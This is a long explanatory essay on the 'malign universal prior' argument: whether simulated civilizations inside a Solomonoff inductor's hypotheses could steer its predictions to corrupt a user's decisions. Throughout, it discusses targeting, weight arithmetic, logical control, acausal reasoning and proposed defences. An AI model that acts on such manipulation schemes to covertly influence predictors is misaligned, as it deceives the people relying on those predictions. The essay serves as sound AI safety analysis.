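Christiano himself doubted that the problem would matter much in realistic cases. In a comment thread, he argued that anyone whose inductor finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than they are is making terrible use of their computing resources. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the inductor "doesn't literally simulate the attacker". It infers how the attacker would act using what she calls metacosmology, roughly a theory of which universes there are and what their inhabitants do, and this need not waste any resources.

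Christiano agreed that the situation is better if the user reasons about Solomonoff induction than if the user's own reasoning approximates it. He still thought it a bad way to learn about the world, because instead of reasoning about other agents who reason about the world, one could learn what they have learned and apply it directly. Kosoy replied that if the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, turned out to have exactly the value that simulators like to simulate, it would be rational to reason about the world by reasoning about simulators.

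A program's output can sometimes be predicted without running the program. Suppose a program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 in a loop and prints the total. Anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can work out that it will print 500,000,500,000. Halfway through, the running program holds the subtotal 125,000,250,000 in memory, but a person using the formula never computes that subtotal. A reasoning inductor could likewise work out the simulators' output without containing the simulators' decision.

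Some idealized agents already work partly by proof. AIXI-tl, Hutter's time-limited version of an agent based on Solomonoff induction, searches for proofs that justify its policies. A civilization is so complicated that there may be no short proof of what it will do in detail. But the inductor needs only the bits that the output rule reads, and for Kosoy's inductor a well-supported guess about them would be enough.

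### Two inductors with the same prediction

Two inductors have both seen x and use only the 990-bit and 1,000-bit programs. One runs the simulators' program and sees it print x followed by a 1. The other proves from the program's text that it has this output. Each uses its own method on the intended program too, and both then calculate the same ratio.

| | Running inductor | Proving inductor |
|---|---|---|
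| Source of the next bit | the program's execution | a theorem about the program |
| Probability of a 1 | 1024/1025 | 1024/1025 |
| Does the simulators' decision occur in the computer? | yes | no |
| Result of reversing the decision in memory | the probability falls to 0 | there is no decision to reverse |

In both cases, the user approves the project and the prediction matches the simulators' choice. The proving inductor's prediction matches because a sound proof can only establish what the program really outputs. But only the running inductor contains a chain of events from the choice to the prediction. With the proving inductor, every instance of the simulators is like the duplicate civilization outside the user's computer, whose decision agrees with the prediction without causing it.

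The technician from the earlier example could also try to intervene on the proving inductor. Suppose one line of the proof states that the simulators send a 1, and the technician changes the 1 to a 0. The prediction may well change, in which case the line is one of its causes. However, the inductor derived the line from the program's text by rules of inference, and nobody in the computer decided anything. The line is a statement about the simulators' decision, so changing it does not change the decision.

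The contrast is less clear for some proofs. If a proof derived the state of the simulators' universe at every step from its state at the step before, the inductor would be executing the program in a cumbersome notation, and the lines of the proof would be related to each other in the same way as the states of a running computer. It would be hard to deny that such a proof contains the decision. At the other extreme, an inductor might prove that any civilization meeting certain conditions sends a 1, without representing any particular civilization. Between these extremes, whether the causal path exists depends on how much of the simulators' decision process the proof reproduces, so a correct prediction isn't enough to show that the path exists.

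### Can the simulators predict their user?

nostalgebraist's 2024 objection concerns what the simulators can know about the inductor. The simulators live inside a program, so they can compute only what a program can compute. M is uncomputable, so they can neither calculate it nor simulate anyone who uses it exactly. Christiano and Xu describe civilizations that search for universes where somebody uses the prior, but these must be computable universes where people use some approximation. nostalgebraist argues that the simulators can influence M but cannot reason about it well enough to benefit, and that they can reason about a practical approximation but may be unable to influence it.

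One reason to think the simulators may be unable to influence the inductor is that nested simulations slow down. If the user's inductor runs the simulators' program, a faithful simulation of the user's universe contains a simulation of the simulators' universe, which contains another simulation of the user, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it, because the computer also has to compute galaxies and other things irrelevant to the prediction. The simulators therefore see the inductor read their broadcast only long after they sent it.

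Efficiency also matters, because people who need predictions by a deadline prefer programs that run quickly. An approximation good enough for practical use will therefore favour fast programs, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior does by taking running time into account. Such an approximation would give almost no weight to a program that computes an entire universe before producing any useful output.

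Commenters replied that the simulators can predict a user well enough without computing the prior. One gave the example of ten experts advising a government. An expert can guess which signals officials use to decide whom to trust, and can exploit this without recreating the government and the other nine experts. Another commenter described several people who each receive different facts about a pyramid and have to find its volume. A participant who is good at geometry can work out, without modeling anyone's thoughts, which of the others have enough information.

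These replies seem right about how little the simulators need to know. In the worked example, they need to know what x is, that the user approves the project if the probability of a 1 exceeds one half, and that their program probably has enough weight to push the probability above that. They don't need the value of M(x1)/M(x). Slowdown is also less of a problem for the inductor's first prediction, because the user's universe contains no copy of the simulators until the user switches the inductor on. The simulators could therefore simulate that universe up to that moment and read off x. Later predictions are harder, because the data may reflect how the user responded to earlier ones. For those, the simulators would have to infer what they could not simulate, a possibility nostalgebraist allows for.

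Commenters also disagreed about whether approximations matter. One treated the simulators' errors as small and the idealized argument as a reasonable guide. In nostalgebraist's view, small errors can change the conclusion, as a thin layer of slow air next to a wing does in aerodynamics. An approximate prior contains simulators who use a cruder approximation, which contains simulators who use a still cruder one, and nobody has shown where the series leads. The commenter answered that chess programs play well even when they look only a few moves ahead and assume random moves after that. Another participant pointed out that a machine can approximate M from below. In reply, nostalgebraist said that because M is not estimable, whoever uses such a machine never knows how bad its current answer is.

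The efficiency argument is hardest to answer for inductors that run programs, because the simulators have no causal path to an inductor that lacks the computing power to run their universe. The argument is weaker against inductors that reason about programs without running them. One reply is that a user may believe simple universes are more probable however long they take to compute. That user would want any good approximation to reflect this belief, and could give weight to a slow program by reasoning about it. So if anyone with limited computing power is ever open to the simulators' influence, it will probably be through an inductor in which the simulators' decision never occurs.

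### Inductors inside each other's hypotheses

The loop of simulations that nostalgebraist describes also occurs in game theory. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers Matching Pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. If both players are computer programs and each predicts the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. Giving them a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether an ordinary program will ever stop, does not help, because each player would then have to predict a machine that also uses the oracle.

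Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. A query names a machine T and a probability p, and asks whether T outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle O is reflective if, for every machine T that is certain to output 0 or 1,

$$P(T^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p) = 1$$

$$P(T^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,p) = 0$$

The oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, a machine could ask the oracle whether its own output will be 1 with probability greater than one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answered 1 more than half the time, the machine would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer 0. Assuming that the oracle answers 1 less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction, so it must answer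 1 exactly half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can meet the conditions for all such machines at once. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the output of a machine using the oracle has two sources of randomness, the machine's own coin flips and the oracle's answers.

Agents with access to this oracle can include each other in their models of the world. Suppose an agent must choose between actions 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u(0) and u(1) lie between 0 and 1. The agent describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

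$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2}$$

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds one half. If u(1) is 0.8 and u(0) is 0.3, the probability is 0.75, the oracle answers 1, and the agent takes the better action. A single query is enough even if the utilities depend on other agents who are making the same kind of query. Fallenstein and colleagues show that such agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'.

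Wyeth and colleagues extend this to agents who don't know each other's strategies. They construct a mixture ζ of all the strategies that a machine with the oracle can compute, such that for every such strategy π there is a constant c > 0 with

$$\zeta(\cdot) \ge c\,\pi(\cdot)$$

The mixture ζ is a strategy that a machine with the oracle can compute, so an agent who predicts with ζ can give positive probability to opponents who also predict with ζ. Solomonoff's prior M lacks this property because none of its programs can compute M. Wyeth gives this as one reason civilizations in computable universes might struggle to coordinate with each other, since they have no oracle for the prior and may be unable to reason about one another.

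Reflective oracles therefore show that inductors can consistently appear inside each other's hypotheses, but not that the simulators would gain anything. One of nostalgebraist's commenters suspects that a message sent through such an oracle would be noise. Simulators who do the opposite of what the oracle predicts get random answers, like the machine that contradicts itself. If they do what it predicts, many different answers may be consistent, and nothing determines which one the oracle gives. Another commenter replies that consistency can still narrow the possible actions a great deal. If only 2 of $2^{100}$ are consistent, the simulators have learned 99 bits. Neither commenter had a formal model. Christiano's impression was that replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle leaves an identical problem. The convergence theorems of Wyeth and colleagues do not settle this, because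 their players learn from a long series of observations, and the simulators never observe the user.

An inductor with a reflective oracle needn't run the simulators' program. Wyeth and colleagues describe how to find a machine's output probability by binary search, asking the oracle first whether it is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten queries locate it to within 1/1024, and the search uses only the machine's description. Whether the simulators' decision causes the prediction then depends on how the oracle arrives at its answers, which the definition doesn't specify. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning an ordinary computer can produce guesses that converge on their answer probabilities, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. If the computer improved its guesses by running the machines for longer and longer,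 it would eventually run the simulators, and their decision would again be a cause of what the user reads.

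## Logical control: settling what a computation outputs

If an inductor predicts the output of the simulators' program by proving what it will be, the simulators' decision never occurs inside the inductor, so it cannot cause the prediction. The prediction still matches the decision because the proof is about the computation in which the simulators decide. Logical control is the dependence of every occurrence of a computation on what that computation outputs, from the point of view of whoever is deciding the output. It needs no signal between the places where the computation occurs.

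### Calculators and twins

The idea developed in online discussions of decision theory. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an algorithm S that receives an input X and must return an output. Suppose S returns Y instead of Z. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X then receives Y and runs accordingly, which Dai calls a computational consequence of the choice. Another program may call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S. The choice of Y also determines how that program runs, which Dai calls a logical consequence. The subroutine's output can also be merely related to S's, for example by being its first bit. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that contains S, so acting in the world means choosing what S returns. This proposal became known as updateless decision theory.

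In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336, although neither calculator affects the other. On Earth, a shared history of calculator-building might explain the match. It could not explain a match with a calculator that aliens had built independently on the far side of the universe, which would agree with ours because of arithmetic. A coincidental match in colour involves no such dependence. If two calculators both happen to be pink, the second would still be pink if the buyer of the first had chosen a green one.

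Calculators don't choose their answers, so Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. An agent and her twin sit in separate rooms and reason identically. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing.

Suppose the agent and its twin both cooperate. If somebody had forced the agent's hand onto the button for defecting, the twin would still have cooperated and the agent would have received $1,001,000. But if their shared reasoning had led to defecting, both would have defected and received $1,000 each. Levinstein and Soares conclude in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that you control what your twin's algorithm outputs, because you control what your own algorithm outputs and your twin runs the same one. Decision theorists disagree about whether an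 agent should choose on this basis, but the twin's choice depends on the shared algorithm's output either way.

Pearl's notation for interventions can express the difference. Forcing the hand is do(act = defect), which changes one physical event and its effects. The other supposition is do(D = defect), where D is the output of the decision procedure. This intervention changes the act, the twin's act and anything else that depends on D, and keeps the rest of the world fixed.

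### The universal prior as a function of one decision

Let D now be the simulators' decision procedure, which returns either "broadcast" or "refrain". Every program that computes their universe contains D, and there is at least one such program for every output rule. Write $p_r$ for the program that combines the universe with the rule r. Some of these programs output x1 if D returns "broadcast" and something else if it returns "refrain". Call the set of their rules R. Then

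$$M(x1) = F(x1) + [D = \text{broadcast}]\;W(x1), \qquad W(x1) = \sum_{r \in R} 2^{-\ell(p_r)}$$

The square bracket equals 1 if D returns "broadcast" and 0 otherwise. F(x1) is the total weight of the programs that output x1 whatever D returns. The formula leaves out programs that output x1 only if D returns "refrain", because these would have to match all of x by accident.

Suppose R contains three rules whose programs are 991, 992 and 992 bits long. Their weights add up to $2^{-990}$, the weight of the single program in the earlier example. The 1,000-bit intended program still continues x with a 0. A running inductor executes each program separately.

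| What is different | Weight behind x1 | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing: D returns "broadcast" | $2^{-990}$ | 1024/1025, about 0.999 |
| a technician reverses the decision in the 991-bit program | $2^{-991}$ | 512/513, about 0.998 |
| D returns "refrain" | 0 | 0 |

The technician's edit changes one instance of the civilization and hardly affects the prediction. D's output determines all three terms of W(x1), and would determine all of them even if there were three million.

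Paul Christiano made a similar point when the researcher Michael Cohen asked him how the inhabitants of a Turing machine could control its output. Christiano replied that they don't care about "their" Turing machine, because they live in infinitely many that output bits in different ways. They care whether x followed by a 1 has more weight in the universal prior than x followed by a 0. Cohen answered that the inhabitants could equally well suppose that they live in one particular machine and ask how likely it is to output what they want. The two approaches rank the options the same way here, because the probability that "their" program outputs x1 when they broadcast is W(x1)/T, where T is the total weight of the programs that contain the simulators and does not depend on what they decide.

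Cohen's main objection was that the simulators cannot know how features of their universe correspond to bits. For every output rule that writes a 1, an equally probable rule writes a 0, so a broadcast might seem as likely to favour a 0 as a 1. Christiano imagined simulators who encode x1 in a beam of photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A rule that swaps the frequencies flips every bit, including those that have to match the user's data, x. If x is 0101, for example, the simulators broadcast 01011 and the swapped rule outputs 10100. The inductor has already discarded that program, so it adds no weight to 01010. Christiano accepted that the simulators could not raise the share of all sequences that begin with a 1. They gain control over the next bit only because x has already eliminated the rules that would flip it.

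They can also keep most of their control while rarely using it. Some programs read coin tosses from their own code, and simulators in these programs could broadcast on only a fraction q of the possible tosses. The second term of the formula then becomes q W(x1), and in the example the probability of a 1 is

$$\frac{1024\,q}{1024\,q + 1}$$

This is still about 0.998 if q is one half and 0.91 if q is one hundredth. The user approves the project for any q above 1/1024. Christiano used this to argue that the attempt could take few resources. Acting with a probability of 1% cuts the expected resource use a hundredfold but loses only about 7 bits of weight.

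### How a choice can settle a number

M(x1) is a number with a fixed definition, so it isn't obvious how anybody's choice could affect it. The LessWrong post *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) gives a simpler example of the same kind, a short program for Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. The program calls the agent's decision procedure twice, once to determine what the predictor put in the first box and once to determine which boxes the agent takes. The program has no parameters, so its code completely determines its output, but that code includes the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure returns "one box", the program outputs 1,000,000, and if it returns "two boxes", the program outputs 1,000.

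The definition of M(x1) likewise includes the simulators' deliberation. Their decision is one of the steps that determine its value, much as 8 + 8 determines the last digit of 6288 + 1048. The decision doesn't change M(x1), because M(x1) doesn't have one value before they decide and another afterwards. Ordinary decisions don't change the future in that sense either, since there is only one future and a decision helps determine it.

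Dai accepts that an algorithm that cares about all mathematical structures would "optimize" whatever parts of mathematics depend on its decisions, as far as it can reason about them. In the LessWrong discussion *ambient control of the arithmetical hierarchy*, one participant describes an updateless agent that controls bits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly typed program eventually stops. In an earlier proposal, the agent controlled the universal prior directly. For example, a program that computes D and stops only if D returns "broadcast" adds its weight to Chaitin's constant only in that case. According to the same discussion, this kind of control had alarmed one person, and another had replied that controlling mathematics is business as usual.

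I find that reply convincing, though incomplete. Any decider that a program can compute settles facts about what that program outputs, and the universal prior just adds up many such facts. It is still difficult to compare the decider's choice with the option the decider rejects.

### Supposing something impossible

If D returns "broadcast", it is impossible for it to have returned "refrain", just as it is impossible for 7 to be even. Philosophers call a statement about what would have followed from such an impossibility a counterpossible. Decision theorists often call it a logical counterfactual when it concerns logic or mathematics. No account of these statements is generally accepted.

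Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories count every counterpossible as true. Schwarz (2018) reaches the same result in *On Functional Decision Theory* by considering proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians accept everything that follows from a false supposition. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) tries to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because physics relies on mathematics, he arrives at a world with radically different laws of nature and perhaps no atoms, and a world like that is useless for comparing two options.

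Schwarz also asks what we may hold fixed. Suppose a decision procedure gives one output for one problem and another for a second. If its first output had been different, would the second have stayed the same? The formula for M(x1) keeps F(x1) constant while D varies, which presupposes an answer. But F(x1) may include programs that compute other civilizations, some of which reason much as the simulators do. If their reasoning would also have led them to refrain, F(x1) would have been smaller too. The definition of M does not determine whether to keep F(x1) constant or let it change with D.

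### The five-and-ten problem

Logical counterfactuals can also go wrong in a case where the right answer is obvious. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. The program knows its own code and the code of its universe, which simply pays out whatever the program takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

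$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = u) \;\wedge\; (A = 10 \rightarrow U = v)$$

where A is the program's choice, U is the payout, and u and v can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which u is greater than v, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

No such proof should exist, because taking the $10 would pay $10. But suppose the search is long enough, and let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

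1. If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. P would then be true. Its first half would be true because the universe pays $5. Its second half would be true because a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true in this logic, and "A = 10" would be false.
3. So a proof of P would guarantee the truth of P, and the program's own proof system can establish this.
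4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P$$

The program therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The claim about the $10 looks false, but it is true because the program does not take the $10. So the proof contains no mistake, and more computation would not help the program.

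The simulators could go wrong in the same way. Suppose D returns "refrain" whenever it finds a proof that refraining is worth 0 and broadcasting is worth −1, and that it can prove refraining changes nothing. D will find such a proof by the same four steps, and refrain. W(x1) then never enters M(x1), although a broadcast might have given the simulators what they wanted.

Demski and Garrabrant consider several repairs. A program that acts on the shortest proof it finds about what its actions lead to would take the $10, because the true payouts have very short proofs. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer as the universe becomes harder to predict, so this repair looks least reliable for a universe with a civilization in it. Adding uncertainty doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong in the case where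 it does face it. Or an agent might always turn left at a fork because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and it expects other disasters in that case.

An agent could instead take each action occasionally at random and learn from the results. This is the most promising fix for ordinary agents, but the simulators never observe what their program outputs, so they would have no results to learn from. Random exploration can also mislead agents who do get results. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee one random theft, but would turn away an applicant whose policy is to steal.

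### Replies

An outside observer can easily say that the program should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that this is because whoever sets up the problem has already divided the world into an agent and an environment with an agent-shaped hole. The formula for M(x1) relies on a similar division. We can replace D with the constant "broadcast" in every program that contains it and see which programs output x1, then do the same with "refrain". Both results are well defined, and no contradiction arises, because we are comparing the outputs of different program texts. The substitution resembles the technician's edit, but made in every program at once, and it gives an outside observer a clear meaning for "depends on D". The simulators still need a way to make the same comparison while they are inside the programs and deciding what D returns.

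Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the lack of a satisfactory account is their theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory, and that working out which things depend on a decision procedure may be its largest open problem. They regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also needs only a narrow range of these suppositions, such as how someone's prediction of it would change if it chose differently. Until the simulators decide, they are in a similar position to the mathematicians, because they don't know either option to be impossible. But the five-and-ten problem shows that an agent can fail to compare its options sensibly even when it doesn't yet know its choice.

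A more radical reply avoids the impossible supposition. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that it arises only if "the agent's algorithm" names one particular mathematical function. If the phrase means whichever algorithm the agent uses, then "the agent's algorithm outputs something else" describes an ordinary possibility, in which the agent uses a different algorithm. Kocurek thinks this reading suits most people, who don't know what algorithm they use. Schwarz similarly suggests that agents should suppose they are the kind of agent who makes a certain choice.

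The suggestion might help simulators who want to know what other people would do, but it does not give them control over M(x1), because the universal prior is the same in every possible world. Simulators who used another algorithm would belong to other programs, which the sum already includes. M(x1) can vary only on the strict reading, on which the same function returns a different output. Kocurek allows that the strict reading may be appropriate for artificial agents who know their own source code, and simulators who have found the program for their own physics might be in that position too.

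For such agents, Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable, and philosophers have already developed several accounts of counterpossibles. Some add impossible worlds to the possible ones and rank them by similarity to ours. Others extend causal models to include mathematical facts, which is close to what the formula with do(D = a) requires. Kocurek favours treating an impossible supposition as a shift in what our words mean. He uses this to answer another of Schwarz's worries, that an agent who supposes a mathematical falsehood while staying certain of arithmetic no longer has coherent probabilities. On his view, the agent may use "not" in a deviant way within the supposition, but the theorist describing the agent's probabilities uses it normally, and the usual axioms hold for the theorist's "not". This shows that the supposition can be coherent, but not whether F(x1) should stay fixed when D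 varies. Kocurek leaves open which account is best.

### When two processes are the same computation

MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing on both, but the same function if the foreign convention is the reverse of ours. MacAskill thinks the physical processes don't determine which description is correct. Most theories of computation also allow many ways of mapping physical states to computational ones. Under one of these mappings, some part of the US economy might by chance match an agent's decision procedure, and the agent would then have to suppose that the economy changes with each option.

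On either description, the foreign calculator's display depends on the same arithmetic as ours, despite the minus signs. If 2 + 2 were 5, our calculator would show 5 and the foreign one would show −5. Dai's logical consequences already include fixed relations of this kind. The output rule that swaps 0 and 1 works like the foreign calculator. Its output depends on D as much as any other rule's does, but it adds weight to the reverse of x1 rather than to x1. The definition of M also leaves no room for interpretation about which bits a program has written.

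Having many possible matchings is a more serious problem when a civilization only resembles the simulators. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that one has 100% logical control over exact copies of oneself and that this control falls off sharply as the resemblance weakens, but they ask how this would work and have no answer. The question doesn't arise for the programs in R, because they compute the same universe from the same start and contain D at the same place and time.

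Two civilizations may need to share only the algorithm that makes the decision. Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, distinguishes a person from the person's decision algorithm. Someone who lets every passing sensation affect a choice can be very hard to predict. If the same person reduces the problem to a simple, abstract one, a predictor may need to reproduce only that reasoning. Soares argues that in such a case the algorithm has control, rather than the whole person. Simulators who decide by a simple argument about the universal prior could therefore share D with civilizations whose biology and physics are nothing like theirs, and W(x1) would then include programs for those universes too. An inductor could also work out what D returns without modelling anyone's history.

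An inductor could know too little for D to control its prediction. MacAskill notes that somebody could predict a choice from a statistic, such as that Scots tend to choose one way and the English another, without representing anyone's reasoning. An inductor that guessed the next bit from civilizations' general tendency to broadcast would be doing the same, so on the most natural reading of subjunctive dependence, D would not control its prediction. MacAskill objects that no sharp line separates a statistic from a model of someone's reasoning, and that it would be odd for the right choice to switch at some arbitrary point between them. There would be no sudden switch if control weakened by degrees, but that would require a measure of resemblance, which nobody has supplied.

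### The causal case as a part of logical control

Yudkowsky and Soares regard causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who copies a calculator's answer depends on it causally, and also subjunctively, since she would have written a different number if the sum had been different. An inductor that runs the simulators likewise depends on them in both ways.

| What D's output bears on | Causal influence? | Logical control? |
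|---|---|---|
| the prediction of an inductor that runs this instance of the simulators | yes | yes |
| the same prediction, for a duplicate civilization outside the user's computer | no | yes |
| the prediction of an inductor that proves what their program outputs | no | yes |
| the exact value of M(x1) | no | yes |
| a guess based only on statistics about civilizations | no | no, on the most natural reading |

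When a row has two answers of "yes", the two effects should not be added together. In the original example with a single 990-bit program, the technician's edit lowers the prediction by 0.999. Supposing that D returns "refrain" lowers it by the same amount, because D's output reaches the prediction through the chain of events in the computer in that example. The two measures differ when D occurs in several places, as in the example with three output rules.

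The causal claim is also better supported. A technician can reverse a decision in memory without making any mathematical statement false, so the claim would hold even if philosophers abandoned logical counterfactuals. Claims of control over M(x1), or over an inductor that only proves things about the simulators, depend on those counterfactuals.

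## Acausal reasoning: how simulators and inductor users take account of each other

The simulators can't broadcast anything useful until they know x, the data that the user's inductor has seen, and nobody tells them what x is. The user, in turn, may suspect that simulators exist and try to predict what they will do. Writers on the universal prior call much of this reasoning "acausal", but they use the word in at least three senses.

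In the weakest sense, knowledge or influence is acausal if no signal passes between the parties. An astronomer who infers from theory that planets exist beyond the observable universe has acausal knowledge of them. In a stronger sense, a choice is acausal if somebody makes it because it is correlated with a choice elsewhere. For example, an agent might cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because her twin reasons in the same way. The strongest sense is acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate reach a bargain. Each models the other and does something the other wants because it expects the same in return.

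### How the simulators find the data

The simulators' program takes no input, so nothing that happens in the user's universe changes what the simulators see, even when an inductor is running their program. Suppose somebody covers the user's camera through an intervention that the laws of the user's universe would not have produced. The data are then x′ instead of x, but the simulators still broadcast x, so the inductor drops their program. If the user had covered the camera in the ordinary course of events, simulators with an accurate model of the user's universe would have foreseen it and broadcast x′.

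The simulators observe their own model of the user, and this model causes their decision. The real user's data match the model's but do not cause the decision, just as the duplicate civilization's decision matched the prediction without causing it. In a running inductor, the simulators therefore choose their target acausally, meaning that they receive no signal. They then affect the prediction through an ordinary chain of causes.

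Michael Cohen suggested that the simulators have one piece of evidence about their output, their own survival. If they believe that somebody is running them to predict data and would stop after a wrong prediction, their survival is evidence that their output has been right so far. Cohen inferred that most of them would want to carry on as before, since they would expect a deliberate error to get them shut off. Christiano thought that this reasoning rested on faulty metaphysics.

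The user's data can affect the simulators' survival, but only by changing how long a running instance lasts, because the inductor may stop executing a program whose output disagrees with the data. While the instance runs, the program's text determines everything the simulators think. They would reach the same conclusions whatever the data were, so they can't infer from their survival which x to broadcast.

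Christiano imagined a civilization that looks for targets by simulating astronomical numbers of other civilizations. It studies which models of computation they develop, what data they give their inductors and which decisions depend on the results. It then samples from these data sequences, favouring those given to inductors whose version of the prior gives the simulating civilization's universe a high weight and whose predictions it most wants to corrupt. If this takes too much computing, the civilization must estimate the same distribution by other means, which Christiano thought might take billions of years.

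The length of a program depends on the choice of universal machine, and Xu guesses that perhaps one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a machine that gives the simulators' universe a large weight. Xu also guesses that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important. Simulators who search for these cases and ignore everything else can concentrate on between a billionth and a trillionth of the possible targets, which is worth about 30 to 40 bits.

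The number of targets matters because the simulators divide their weight among them. In the worked example, their 990-bit program had 1,024 times the weight of the intended program, but they broadcast only one sequence. If they instead find 1,024 inductors that matter equally to them, each with different data, and use ten random bits to choose which sequence to broadcast, each target receives 1/1,024 of their weight. The user's predicted probability of a 1 then falls from 0.999 to 1/2. With 32 targets, it would be 32/33, or about 0.97.

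Cohen pointed out that a program could carry out this search without containing simulators, by looking directly for data on which important decisions depend and outputting them without ever deviating. He guessed that the instructions for this would take about 30 bits. For the simulators, he guessed a total of 96 bits for a civilization to appear before any output has begun, find a way to control the output, decide to imitate important data and decide to deviate. He later lowered this to about 81, which would still give the honest program $2^{51}$ times the weight. Christiano replied that it would be simpler for a program to look for patterns that civilizations can build deliberately. The comparison is very uncertain, since Cohen's own range for the honest program was 18 to 100 bits.

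The simulators' model of the user also has to be very accurate, because a single wrong bit in x eliminates their program. If the data depend on the details of a planet's history, reproducing that history could take an enormous amount of computation. One participant in the debate thought this difficulty might make the exact prior harmless once someone conditions it on real data. The difficulty would not protect a user who only reasons about the prior, because that user is no better than the simulators at telling whether a simulation gets the history exactly right.

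Xu describes a defence that uses this difficulty. The user lets precise historical data determine which universal machine defines the prior. Simulators who lack the computing power to recompute the history don't know which version of the prior to target, so they can't gain an advantage by concentrating on versions that favour them. The defence fails if simulators in some universes can recompute the history anyway, and it may fail if civilizations in different universes can coordinate.

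### What the user can know about the simulators

With a running inductor, the user needs no opinion about the simulators, because their program prints a 1 whether or not anyone expects it to. A reasoning inductor has to form a belief about what they broadcast, and their decision matters only if that belief depends on it. Christiano gave three ways in which it could:

- The simulators commit themselves to a policy early enough for the user to reason about it.
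- Their policy is predictable enough to be correlated with the user's predictions.
- The user can simulate them, in a universe with reflective oracles.

If the simulators cannot influence what the user believes about them, Christiano said, the whole project of manipulation fails at the start.

A variant of the worked example shows how much the user needs to know. Let the simulators' program be 997 bits long, so that it has eight times the weight of the 1,000-bit intended program. If the user thinks the simulators broadcast x followed by a 1 with probability r, and otherwise don't output x at all, the predicted probability of a 1 is

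$$\frac{8r}{8r+1}$$

| What the user has to go on | Prediction if the simulators broadcast | Prediction if they refrain |
|---|---|---|
| a proof of what they do | 0.89 | 0 |
| a guess that is right nine times in ten | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| only the fact that half of such civilizations broadcast | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The middle row shows the predictions when the guess is right. A user who approves the project when the prediction is above one half will then approve it if the simulators broadcast and reject it if they refrain, even though the user neither runs the simulators nor proves anything about them. In the last row, the user approves the project either way. The general habits of civilizations strongly affect this prediction, but no individual civilization can change it by deciding differently.

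Early commitment presumably helps because a user with limited resources can follow a civilization's history only so far. Simulators who commit early for this reason do so because their act is connected with the user's reasoning. That makes their choice acausal in a stronger sense than that no signal passes. Christiano's main doubt about the manipulation argument was whether any sophisticated civilization would be motivated to try it. He thought this might depend on how much reasoning the inductor had time to do, since that determines whether its prediction is connected with the civilization's decisions in the right way.

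The two sides can also model each other. A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* imagines a very intelligent mind that wizards summon to save their world. It has no memories and wonders why it is this particular mind rather than something else. It uses what Kosoy calls metacosmology to conclude that many civilizations would simulate exactly its point of view because they expected it to reach this conclusion. In one of the story's two endings, the mind sets out to fulfil the simulators' desires, and in the other it just predicts how they will alter the simulation. Both endings involve mutual modelling, but only the first resembles a bargain.

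### If nobody uses the prior

A user's choice may be correlated with the choices of other users too. Xu observes that how humanity reasons is evidence of how civilizations in other universes reason. If we decide that the universal prior is too dangerous to use for decisions, they may decide the same. Simulators would then expect to have nobody to influence and would have no reason to spend resources on broadcasting.

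Xu adds that this symmetry breaks if civilizations in some universes do not notice the danger or cannot coordinate to avoid it. For example, a civilization with enormous computing power might start making decisions with a close approximation to the prior as soon as someone there discovered it.

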